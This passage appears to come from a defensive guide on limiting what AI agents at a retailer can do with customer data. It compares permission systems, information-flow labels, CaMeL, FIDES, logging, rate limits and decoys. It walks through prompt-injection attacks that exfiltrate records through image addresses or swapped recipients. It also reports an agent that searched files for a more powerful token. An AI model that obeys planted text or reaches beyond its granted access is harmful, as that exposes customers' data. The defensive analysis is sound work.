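- Conseca has a language model write a policy for each task. Shi and colleagues criticize it for having no fixed procedure to verify the policies that the model produces.

MiniScope's approach assumes that each task has a single smallest set of sufficient permissions, but there may be several. Suppose the retailer stores delivery dates in both its order records and its support cases. An agent could look up a date with permission to read either one, and neither permission includes the other. Someone has to decide which data is more sensitive, because the list of scopes doesn't show that.

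Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of access and draws on a budget to get more. The budget refills over time, and the extra access expires automatically. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use before choosing one. Its owner sets the most access it may ever request, and the company's security team forbids certain combinations of access entirely.

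The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. It includes a multiplier:

s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. One such combination is access to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third at any price. Giving up access doesn't reset the count during a session, because the model still has what it read.

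This rule would stop the retailer's agent from doing its whole job in one session. After it read a stranger's ticket and a customer's record, it couldn't send the reply, so a person would have to. The retailer might accept that for refunds but not for 400 tickets a day. Elastic least privilege has no test results yet, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work.

### Can models write their own permissions?

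Progent and Conseca rely on a language model to judge what access a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* describes AuthBench, a benchmark that tests this judgment separately. A model receives a task and a computer environment, then writes a policy stating which files an agent may read, change or run. The benchmark has 120 tasks with permissions that people have reviewed. It also checks whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack still succeeds.

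*Trust Is Not a Score* reports that leading models left out permissions the task needed and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Telling a model to be stricter therefore wouldn't be enough. For example, when setting permissions for a task about a late parcel, a model might leave out the delivery lookup but allow an export of the customer list. A stricter instruction might remove the export, but the task would still fail without the lookup.

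Training may improve a model's judgment about how much access to give. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a case study in which an agent assigned parts of a land boundary review to helper agents. The ordinary model gave the legal helper a whole folder of documents and three tools, while a model trained for this purpose gave it one document and one tool. The trained model completed all five runs and the ordinary one completed four. Five runs are too few to show that narrower access improved the work, but it didn't stop the trained model from completing it.

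### What the defenses leave open

A low attack success rate can make a defense look stronger than it is. If an agent ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails even when the defense would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured what a defense would allow by testing it on tool calls that the agent never made.

Researchers generated 3,551 different tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks. Some were necessary for the task. Others used an unrelated tool, opened the wrong file or did what an attacker wanted. They weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, from 1 for reading the user's own data to 27 for an irreversible payment to a stranger. The main score is the weighted share of unnecessary calls that a defense allowed.

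The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the security decisions. The unweighted column counts every unnecessary call equally.

| Defense | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted | Unweighted | Planted attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 20.7% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 11.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
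| Progent | 10.3% | 17.0% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 17.3% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | 53.7% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

Permission Assistant checks each call against the user's request. CaMeL turns the request into a program and tracks where each piece of data came from. AC4A has a model write one policy at the start of the task. Auto mode lets Claude Code run commands without asking the user, and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the approved environment.

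The unweighted figures are more relevant to customer data. The main score gives the lowest weight to reading a file the task doesn't need, because reading changes nothing, but an unnecessary read can be the start of a breach at a company that holds customer records. Extra reads may also explain Auto mode's high figure, since they are usually neither destructive nor irreversible.

Restricting tools by name isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues scored a list that allowed every tool the task needed, with any details, and found that it permitted 35.5% of unnecessary calls by weight. A list that also fixed the exact details permitted 0.2%. For the retailer, fixing the details would mean allowing the lookup tool only for Ana's order.

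The ranking of the defenses is uncertain because their margins of error overlap, except for Auto mode's, and repeating a test on the same input changed the scores. Progent's 10.3% counts each call only at the earliest point where the agent could make it. Counting calls at every step lowered the figure to 3.4%, because Progent narrows access as the task proceeds. AgentDojo's own checks could confirm only 27% of the labels for necessary and unnecessary calls, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules.

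### Tasks that need many records

Narrow permissions help much less when the task is broad. Suppose the retailer also sells to businesses and has 3,000 open sales leads. A manager asks an agent to review all of them and choose the 20 most promising. The agent needs to read all 3,000 records to do this, so no least-privilege rule can reduce N below 3,000 without preventing the work.

The retailer can still keep everything else out of the agent's reach. In SalesBleed, the planted text was in a lead, but the agent could also query accounts and contacts. If the agent could read only leads, an attacker would get at most 3,000 records instead of the whole CRM. The lookup tool could also leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers, which the agent doesn't need to judge a lead.

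Splitting the task can reduce the agent's access further. The retailer could start a separate session for each lead, let the agent read only that lead and have it return a score from 1 to 10. Ordinary software would then sort the scores. Text planted in a lead could get the agent to score that lead a 10, but the agent couldn't read the other 2,999 in that session. This approach takes 3,000 sessions and doesn't suit every request. To find duplicate leads, for example, an agent may have to compare the records.

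When an agent does need many records at once, the company has to control where the data can go after the agent reads it.

### Does narrow access make agents useless?

The results in Ajar show that restrictions can prevent an agent from completing many tasks, but don't have to. Progent and AC4A allowed similar shares of unnecessary calls, yet the agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made the decisions, the drop in task completion under AC4A grew from 35.1 to 46.4 percentage points. Progent caused no drop with the larger model, but a 5.2-point drop with the smaller one.

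If the same losses applied to the retailer's 400 daily tickets, Permission Assistant's 11.3-point loss would send about 45 more tickets to staff each day. At five minutes each, that is almost four hours of work. AC4A's 35.1-point loss would send about 140 more tickets, or nearly 12 hours of work, which might well cost more than the agent saves.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary company security settings reduce coding agents' performance. They gave 12 agents 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under stricter policies. The strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most files read-only and allowed connections only to approved addresses.

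Every agent completed fewer tasks under the strictest policy, with drops of 7.1 to 18.3 points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in completed tasks but the largest increase in cost, because it spent more to get around the obstacles.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. The other 82 had a permitted solution, but the agents did not always find it. The agents were not told the policy and saw only an error when they hit a limit. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Agents might do better if they knew the limits, and Progent does give the agent a reason when it blocks a call. The losses are slightly overstated because some of the original graders rejected correct solutions. On one task, correcting the grader raised the success rate under the strictest policy from 0% to 80.6%.

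These tests involved coding and simulated office work, so they can't be used to predict the loss at a support desk, which may well be smaller. In Ajar, a model had to infer from a free-form request what the agent would need, and wrong guesses blocked useful calls. At the retailer, Ana's login identifies her, so a fixed rule can give the agent her record every time, and no model has to guess which record the agent needs.

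## Limiting where customer data can go

Narrow credentials reduce the number of records an agent can open, but they don't control what it does with a record afterwards. The retailer's support agent has to read customer records and strangers' tickets and send replies. The retailer can still control where the data goes by tracking the source of each piece of data, restricting the addresses that the agent's output can reach, or having a person approve certain messages.

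### Labels for readers and trust

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to every value a program handles. The labels stay with the value when the program copies it or combines it with others. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents with two kinds of label:

- A reader label lists who may see the value.
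- A trust label shows whether the value comes from a trusted source. A ticket from the public is untrusted because anyone could have written it.

When software combines several values, the result may go only to people who may read all of them:

allowed readers = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

A text that draws on several sources is trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. For example, if two customers, Ana Ortiz and Ben, may each read only their own record and the support staff may read both, then only the support staff may read a text that draws on both records.

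Language models make labeling harder because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input influenced which words of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the combined label of everything in the input. This is safe but often too strict, because once the agent has read one untrusted ticket, everything it writes in that conversation counts as untrusted.

A value extracted from untrusted text is still untrusted. For example, in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, an email address that a model takes from an untrusted message keeps the untrusted label. The paper proves that, in its formal model, changes to untrusted data can't influence any value that the software still labels as trusted.

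### Two rules and a planted sales lead

Before the agent acts, software outside the model checks the labels against two rules:

1. Data may go only to recipients whom all its sources allow.
2. Untrusted text may not decide a sensitive action, such as sending a message or changing a record.

The table shows how these rules apply to an attack like SalesBleed, in which a stranger planted text in a sales lead. The labels at each step describe everything the agent has read so far.

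| Step | Trusted? | Allowed readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the agent to process a new lead | Yes | Anyone | Goes ahead |
| The agent reads the lead | No | Sales staff | Goes ahead |
| The planted text leads the agent to query the account table | No | Sales staff | Goes ahead, unless the company classes this query as sensitive |
| The agent puts account data into the address of an outside image | No | Sales staff | Both rules block it |

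The first rule blocks the image because the owner of the outside server isn't on the sales staff. The second blocks it because untrusted text influenced the choice of address. The agent has still read accounts that the task didn't require, so there was unauthorized access but no exposure.

Each rule is weaker alone. With only the first, planted text could still make the agent delete records or send staff false information. With only the second, a manager could have the agent email the customer list to an outside partner, because the instruction would come from a trusted person.

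The software also has to check the agent's replies. Costa and colleagues normally treat a reply to the user as harmless and check the rules only before tool calls, but in SalesBleed the data left through an image in a reply. Their design can also check every action, including replies, and a company whose chat window loads images would need that version.

Applied strictly, the second rule would stop the support agent from answering anyone, because the agent reads an untrusted ticket before every reply. Costa and colleagues solve this by applying the rule to only some parts of an action. The decision to send a message and the choice of recipient must be trusted, but the message itself may draw on untrusted text. At the retailer, the support software could decide before opening the ticket that a reply will go to the logged-in customer. It would then check the reply's contents under the first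 rule. If the agent included Ben's order in a reply to Ana, only support staff would be allowed to read the message, so the software would block it. This works whether planted text or an ordinary mistake led the agent to include Ben's order.

### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often test these defenses on AgentDojo, the test set that Progent's developers also used. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 97 legitimate tasks and a set of attacker goals, such as emailing a security code to an outside address. Each task is paired with every goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations, so results from different versions aren't always comparable.

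In each case, the attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks what happened, for example whether the agent sent the message. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too. They report three scores:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it
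- the share of cases in which it completes the task under attack, without harmful side effects
- the share of cases in which the attacker's goal succeeds

A defense needs good scores for both completed tasks and blocked attacks. An agent that does nothing would block every attack.

The original attacks no longer challenge some newer models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used a recent model, so no attack succeeded on its selection of the original cases, whatever the defense. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a later test, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and outside text that contains helpful instructions. AgentDyn is closer to a support desk, where the agent should follow many of the requests in a ticket.

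### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has one model plan the task before anything untrusted comes in. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system builds on his proposal to pair a model that plans the work but never receives outside text with one that reads outside text but can't use tools.

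That separation isn't enough by itself. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make the second model return an attacker's address instead. The agent carries out exactly the steps it planned, but the document goes to the wrong person. CaMeL adds labels to prevent this:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
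2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The second model extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it.
4. The software labels every value with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's policies. If the recipient's address comes from an untrusted source, it can ask the user for approval.

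CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. But according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the two-model design can't handle tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. The retailer could prepare procedures for common requests, such as a late parcel or a refund, and let the ticket determine which one to use. Staff would have to handle unusual requests.

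The guarantee doesn't cover the values in a planned call. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A policy that accepted only trusted IDs would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the real request until someone confirmed it, because the daughter's ID came from a message too.

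On newly written test cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defense. With CaMeL, only 2.5% succeeded, but the agent completed just 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to detect planted instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded with CaMeL and three with PromptArmor, which is too small a difference to show which is safer. The difference in completed tasks is much larger, although the agent completed a much larger share of its tasks with CaMeL in the *Ajar* tests.

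PromptArmor's result may also not hold against an attacker who has studied it. Ji and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have defeated many text-based filters. How well such defenses work can also depend heavily on the model. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that a defense that halves attack success on Claude Haiku may not help at all on Llama 3.1 8B.

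CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each has its own CaMeL system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that read a database of job applicants, another that sent messages, and a coordinator. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack, but text planted in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, with the planted text, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, so it also sent the email.

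Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions separately from untrusted data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the new design. Agents completed fewer tasks with the new design, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. None of the tests used policies on data, so they measured whether planted text could change the agents' steps, but not whether it could change a recipient within a planned step.

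### FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data and shows the model only a name for it. The model can then pass the data to another tool by name without reading it. For example, it can forward three emails to the user's colleague without seeing any text planted in them.

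When the next step depends on what the hidden text contains, the planning model can have a separate model without tools answer a question about it, and restrict the answer to yes or no. Planted text might make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction. Each answer can also leak at most one bit of information, but an outsider who received 34 answers could learn a ten-digit phone number, which contains about 33 bits.

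Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked the agent.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

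In the paper's tests, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. However, it completed only 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 84% for an agent without rules. Some of this loss was intentional, because several banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the second rule forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the names of stored values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

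Only the rules stopped all the attacks. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed misjudged cases. With the rules, none succeeded against either. Hiding untrusted text mainly lets the agent complete more tasks without breaking the rules.

This perfect score depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where planted text could appear. A company wouldn't know those places in advance.

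FIDES also guarantees only that data can't flow directly to the wrong recipient. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may still learn something from its choices. If the retailer's agent contacted a debt collection service only for customers with unpaid bills, anyone who saw the request would know the customer owed money, even if the request contained no payment data.

### Labels on tools instead of data

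SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, puts labels on tools, agents and databases instead of individual values. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which a system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change. It has four parts:

- A map records which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another during the task.
- A database holds the rules.
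- A decision engine compares each new tool call with the map and the rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user.
- A memory component clears the agent's context after each request and brings back only the earlier information that the next request needs.

Each tool's label describes what the tool acts on, what it can do, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are personal and can be trusted. One sample rule blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. This would stop an agent from emailing customer records to a thief, but it could also stop the retailer's agent from emailing Ana about her own order, because the lookup tool's label doesn't show whose record the agent read. Rules can also check whether a recipient's address matches a fixed pattern, such as a company domain, but customers' addresses don't share a pattern.

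SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, so it protects data only if someone anticipated how that data could leak. Its rules apply to tool calls, but the image in SalesBleed was part of a reply.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues measured performance on ordinary tasks with a different test, API-Bank, so this result doesn't show how many AgentDojo tasks the agent could still complete. In one version of API-Bank, SEAgent performed about as well as the unprotected agent and wrongly blocked only two tasks. In another version, which used the memory component, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. Ji and colleagues call this drop modest, but correctness on tasks that needed two tools fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

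### Meta's Rule of Two

A company can apply some of the same reasoning without a labeling system. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the agent, or another reliable check must be in place. The rule resembles the three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers actions such as changing an address or issuing a refund.

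The retailer's support agent has all three properties. The retailer could deny it access to the CRM and have it answer only general questions, or have it accept requests only from staff. For ordinary tickets, restricting what the agent can do is the most practical choice. The agent could write the reply and other software could send it to the address on file, while a person approves refunds and changes to customer records.

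The Rule of Two is simpler than labels but less precise. It doesn't examine what a message contains, so a reply to Ana with Ben's order in it could still go out. It also applies to one session at a time, so if an agent copies planted text into the staff notes and a later session treats those notes as trusted, the text bypasses the rule. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or replace least privilege.

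### Allowlists, link previews and redaction

An outbound allowlist names the domains that the agent's output may contact and blocks all others. It has to apply to every program that might open an address, including the employee's browser, the chat service and any background service that opens files. Someone also has to review the list, because a domain on it can expire and get a new owner, as happened in ForcedLeak. Even an up-to-date list restricts only which domains receive data, so if it includes a public file-sharing service, the agent could still upload customer records to a stranger's account there.

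The retailer can turn off automatic link previews in chat channels where agents post, so the chat service doesn't contact a server as soon as a link appears. The link would then leak data only if an employee clicked it by mistake.

A filter fails when it interprets an address differently from the program that opens it. For example, a filter that looks for familiar domain endings such as .com and .org may treat an address with a newer ending as ordinary text, while the browser recognizes the address and contacts the server. The filter and the browser therefore need to use the same rules. The filter also has to act before the browser receives the text, or the request may go out anyway, as in SalesBleed.

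A safer approach is to stop agents from writing web addresses at all. Meta suggests limiting an agent's web requests to addresses that trusted sources have returned. If Ana needs a tracking link, the agent can mark where it belongs in the reply, and the support software can insert the link from the delivery system. The agent then can't add customer data to the address.

Redaction, which removes sensitive information from text, works best for data with a fixed format, such as a 16-digit card number. Names and medical details are harder to detect. Planted text could also cause the agent to write a card number in a form that the filter doesn't recognize. The retailer should therefore redact records before the agent reads them. For example, the lookup tool could leave out the card number so that the agent never receives it.

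### When a person should approve

Human approval works best when the mistake is easy to see. A reviewer would probably notice an export of 2,000,000 records attached to an email about one parcel, or a reply meant for Ana but addressed to somebody else. She may not notice data hidden in an image address, and she can't tell from a polite message that the customer is an impostor. The reviewer also shouldn't be the person who made the request, since in BodySnatcher the attacker could confirm his own changes.

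Willison, Meta, and Costa and colleagues all warn that reviewers will approve requests out of habit, but none of them measured how often this happens. One vendor reported a 93% approval rate for its coding agent, but that figure doesn't show how many of the approvals were habitual. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in two of 11 attacks on agents, which shows that people can contribute to a failure but not how often they miss a bad request.

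Reviewers are still likely to lose concentration. If one in 10,000 of the retailer's replies contained another customer's data, someone who reviewed all 400 replies a day would see such a reply about every 25 days and approve thousands of correct ones in between. The retailer could measure the problem by occasionally adding test messages with the wrong recipient and counting how many the reviewer stops.

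Reviewers should therefore see only the actions that could do serious harm and that software can't check. At the retailer, these might include:

- sending customer data to an address that isn't on file
- sending data about more than one customer outside the company
- making a file or table public
- changing the email address or phone number that a customer uses to log in
- adding a domain to the allowlist

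If this produced eight requests a day, a reviewer could spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes. Each request should show where the data came from and where it is going. SEAgent's approval message includes this path and a short explanation of the risk. It also lets the user choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception. A tired employee could choose this carelessly, so the retailer should let only its security team create exceptions.

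### What labels cannot do

Labels can't prevent a leak if they are wrong. Companies have few ready-made labels for their data, so software often has to infer them. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, which is too strict if someone has shared the email more widely. Labels that are too permissive are more dangerous. If the retailer marks all CRM records as trusted because they are in its own database, that includes sales leads that strangers submitted through its website. An attacker could then plant text in a lead to control where the agent sends data.

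The system can also be wrong about who the user is. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. CaMeL would therefore release Ana's record to a thief who had logged in as her, as a database check would.

Free-text summaries cause a different problem. If a manager asks for a summary of 400 tickets to share with a delivery company, it might say only that parcels often arrive late in one city. But its label reflects every ticket the model read, so software blocks it from leaving the company. Someone then has to check whether it is safe to share, and may miss a customer's name in the middle of a paragraph. Text planted in one ticket could also make the model leave out complaints, so the summary could be false even if it goes to the right person and breaks neither rule.

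Labels also don't show whether an authorized recipient needs the data. A sales employee may have permission to read every account in her region, so the rules allow an agent to send her the full list the day before she leaves for a competitor. Ana's former husband may still be an authorized contact on her account, and the agent could send him her new address. The retailer has to correct his access in its records, because the label only reflects those records.

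## Detecting, stopping and reporting an incident

Limits on access and outbound data will not stop every leak. When a leak happens, the number of records a company loses depends partly on how soon it notices and stops the agent. The company then has to find out what happened and decide whom to tell.

### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

A misused agent's queries are often valid, as they were in SalesBleed, so alarms for failed logins and refused requests don't detect them.

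The CRM's log may also identify the wrong party, because an agent that uses an employee's login appears as that employee. If the log shows only that the retailer's shared service account opened Ben's record at 2:03 p.m., an investigator can't tell who or what made the query, which ticket was involved or who received the result.

An agent can work smoothly for months while nobody checks what it opens. Spain's data protection agency calls this the "illusion of reliability", according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. The agent looks efficient and consistent, but the company doesn't properly understand its behavior or have evidence of it.

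### What a useful log records

A useful log entry connects a tool call to an agent, a person and a task. The table shows an entry for a call in which the retailer's agent opened the wrong record.

| Field | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent, version 12, session 8841 | Which software made the call, and under which instructions |
| User | Ana Ortiz, logged in | Whom the agent was acting for |
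| Task | Ticket 7702, late parcel | Why the agent made the call |
| Tool | Customer lookup | What the agent did |
| Records | One, Ben's account | How many records it opened, and whose |
| Destination | Ana's chat window | Who received the result |

An agent working on Ana's ticket should not open Ben's account. Software can compare the customer on the ticket with the account holder on every call the agent makes, and raise an alert after a single mismatch. Some mismatches will be innocent, for example when Ana asks about a present that Ben ordered for her, so a person has to check the alerts.

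Software outside the model should write the log entries, because the model's account of its work may be incomplete or influenced by text an attacker has planted. The agent also shouldn't have permission to edit or delete the log. If it passes work to a helper agent, the helper's entries need to include the original session number, or the investigator won't be able to link them to that session.

The destination is the hardest field to fill in. The retailer's log can show that the agent sent a reply, but not that a browser loaded an image from that reply and sent data to a stranger. The request for the image appears in the network's logs, or in the vendor's logs if the vendor's servers made it, as they did in two of the ReLeak attacks.

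### Logs also hold customer data

Detailed logs create another collection of customer data that can leak. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three unencrypted databases without passwords from the home services business of the retailer Sears. They held 3.7 million chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, including names, home addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and details of repairs. Some recordings ran for hours and picked up household noise after the call had ended.

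Sears secured the databases shortly after Fowler reported them. Wharton argues that recording every interaction made an ordinary configuration mistake much more serious.

McKinsey also kept a large amount of data in one place. In a test on February 28, 2026, an agent from the security company CodeWall broke into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. Within two hours, it had access to 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data beyond the researcher's test.

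The retailer can reduce this risk by logging an account number instead of the customer's details. It can also delete full transcripts after a fixed period. At 400 tickets a day, keeping transcripts for 30 days instead of a year would reduce the number it holds from 146,000 to 12,000.

However, early deletion can destroy the evidence of a leak. OpenAI's records of the Medicare breach date from as late as 54 days after the event, so a 30-day limit would have been too short. The retailer could keep the brief entries for a year and the full transcripts for 90 days, which would mean holding 36,000 transcripts at a time. After deleting the transcripts of an older incident, it could still use the brief entries to count the records involved.

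### Volume alerts and rate limits

A volume alert warns a company when an agent reads more records than usual. The retailer's agent averages about 17 records an hour, so the retailer might set the alert to go off when the agent reads the records of 100 different customers within an hour. An agent that copies 100 records a second would set it off after one second.

A slow leak could stay below the threshold. One extra record an hour would raise the daily total from 400 to 424, which looks like a slightly busy day, but would expose 8,760 records in a year. Comparing the ticket with the record would catch this, because that check doesn't depend on volume.

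An alert only helps if something stops the agent. Suppose an engineer at the retailer needs five minutes to read the alert and cut off the agent. If the agent leaks 100 records a second, the retailer loses 30,000 in that time. A rate limit of one record a second would reduce the loss to 300. The table shows the most the retailer could lose with and without the limit.

| Reading speed | Stopped after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours |
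|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records a second | 30,000 | 360,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 1 record a second | 300 | 3,600 | 86,400 |

Even five minutes can be too slow, because the intruder in the Drift breach copied Cloudflare's support cases in less than four. WorkOS noticed its intruder only after the copying had ended. The alert should therefore suspend the agent automatically and let a person decide whether to restart it. A false alarm that stopped the retailer's agent for an hour would delay about 17 tickets, which staff could handle themselves.

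A rate limit has to count records rather than requests. If one request can return 10,000 records, an agent limited to one request a second could copy the retailer's whole database in 200 seconds. The limit also has to cover all of an agent's sessions and helpers together. Fifty helpers with separate limits of one record a second could take 15,000 records in five minutes.

### Decoy credentials and decoy customers

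A decoy credential is a password or key that gives no access and has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. The retailer could put one in a configuration file. An agent that searched the files for a more powerful token, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, might try the decoy and set off an alarm.

A decoy doesn't detect an agent that only reads it. The coding assistant that sent a whole configuration file to an outside model ten times never tried to use most of the passwords in it. To detect such a leak, the company would have to search outgoing text for the decoy.

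Decoys also work for records. The retailer could add invented customers to its CRM and raise an alarm whenever an agent opens one. If d of N records are decoys and an agent opens m records at random, the chance that it opens at least one decoy is about:

1 − (1 − d ÷ N)^m

With 200 decoys among 2,000,000 customers, an agent that opened 400 records would have a 4% chance of opening a decoy. At 30,000 records, the chance would be 95%. Decoys spread at random are therefore better at detecting bulk copying than small thefts. A thief who wanted only the 50 largest customers would probably avoid every decoy, unless the retailer had made some look like large customers. Routine nightly exports would need to leave out the decoys to avoid setting off the alarm.

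### A study of credential leaks

In June 2026, Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested a prototype that looks for credential leaks at three points:

1. Before the model writes anything, a probe examines its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded typical activations on 500 harmless prompts, then trained a small neural network to recognize the differences when a prompt sought a credential.
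2. After the model writes a reply, software searches the reply for decoy credentials that the researchers placed in the model's input.
3. Across the whole conversation, a running score adds up how much each reply seems to reveal about the secret. This is meant to catch an attacker who extracts a password one character at a time.

The probe works better than a text filter when the model disguises a secret, for example by writing it backwards or in a different code. The disguised text no longer looks like a credential, but the model still has to process the original. In the tests, text filters performed worse under several disguises, while the probe's results stayed stable.

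The table shows the results for single-message attacks. The false alarms come from 1,000 harmless prompts, some involving legitimate tool use.

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Filter on outgoing text | 55% | 8% |
| Search for decoys | 30% | 0% |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

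Most companies would get something closer to the 71%. The probe needs access to the model's internal values, which providers of commercial models generally don't offer, so Chauhan and Revankar tested it on small models that anyone can download.

Even a low false alarm rate can produce a lot of work. If the full prototype checked one message in each of the retailer's 400 daily tickets, it would raise about seven false alarms a day. If one ticket in 10,000 contained an attack, staff would see nearly 200 false alarms for each attack the prototype caught.

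A separate test of the running score used 50 invented conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, 4 to 8 turns contained an attempt to leak part of a secret. The score detected 90% of these attacks without blocking any harmless conversation. A filter that judged each reply separately caught 12%, and the decoys caught 6%.

The score missed conversations in which the leaks came early and the session ended before the total reached the limit. A single reply can add at most 4.09 bits to the score, and the limit was 10 bits, so the score can't trigger a block before the third leaking reply. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation. Because there were only 50 conversations, the true detection rate for attacks of this kind could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

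The chance that a decoy catches a thief depends on how many real credentials are next to it. With m real credentials and k decoys, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as:

k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here β is the chance that the software misses a decoy in the reply. With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, the system would detect 79% of thefts of a single credential, assuming the thief chooses at random. The decoys are useless if the project's instructions name the real credential.

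The prototype does not cover credentials that an agent passes to a tool as part of a call, which is how agents often use them. It also does not cover compromised host software or leaks through side channels. The researchers call their results preliminary. They tested for leaks of credentials rather than customer records. Leaks of customer records are harder to detect because an address in a reply may be what the customer asked for.

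### The response, step by step

The retailer has to stop the loss before it investigates, because every second could cost another 100 records. It would then respond in this order:

1. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes refresh tokens. The company should also replace any password or key that the agent could have read.
2. **Stop the running sessions and child agents.** Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so a running agent may keep its access for a while. Helper agents may also have tokens of their own. Scheduled jobs need to stop too, or the agent may start again overnight.
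3. **Preserve the transcripts.** The company should copy the conversation, the tool calls and their results, the agent's instructions and the version of the model. Temporary workspaces may disappear when a session ends, so the system should save them automatically.
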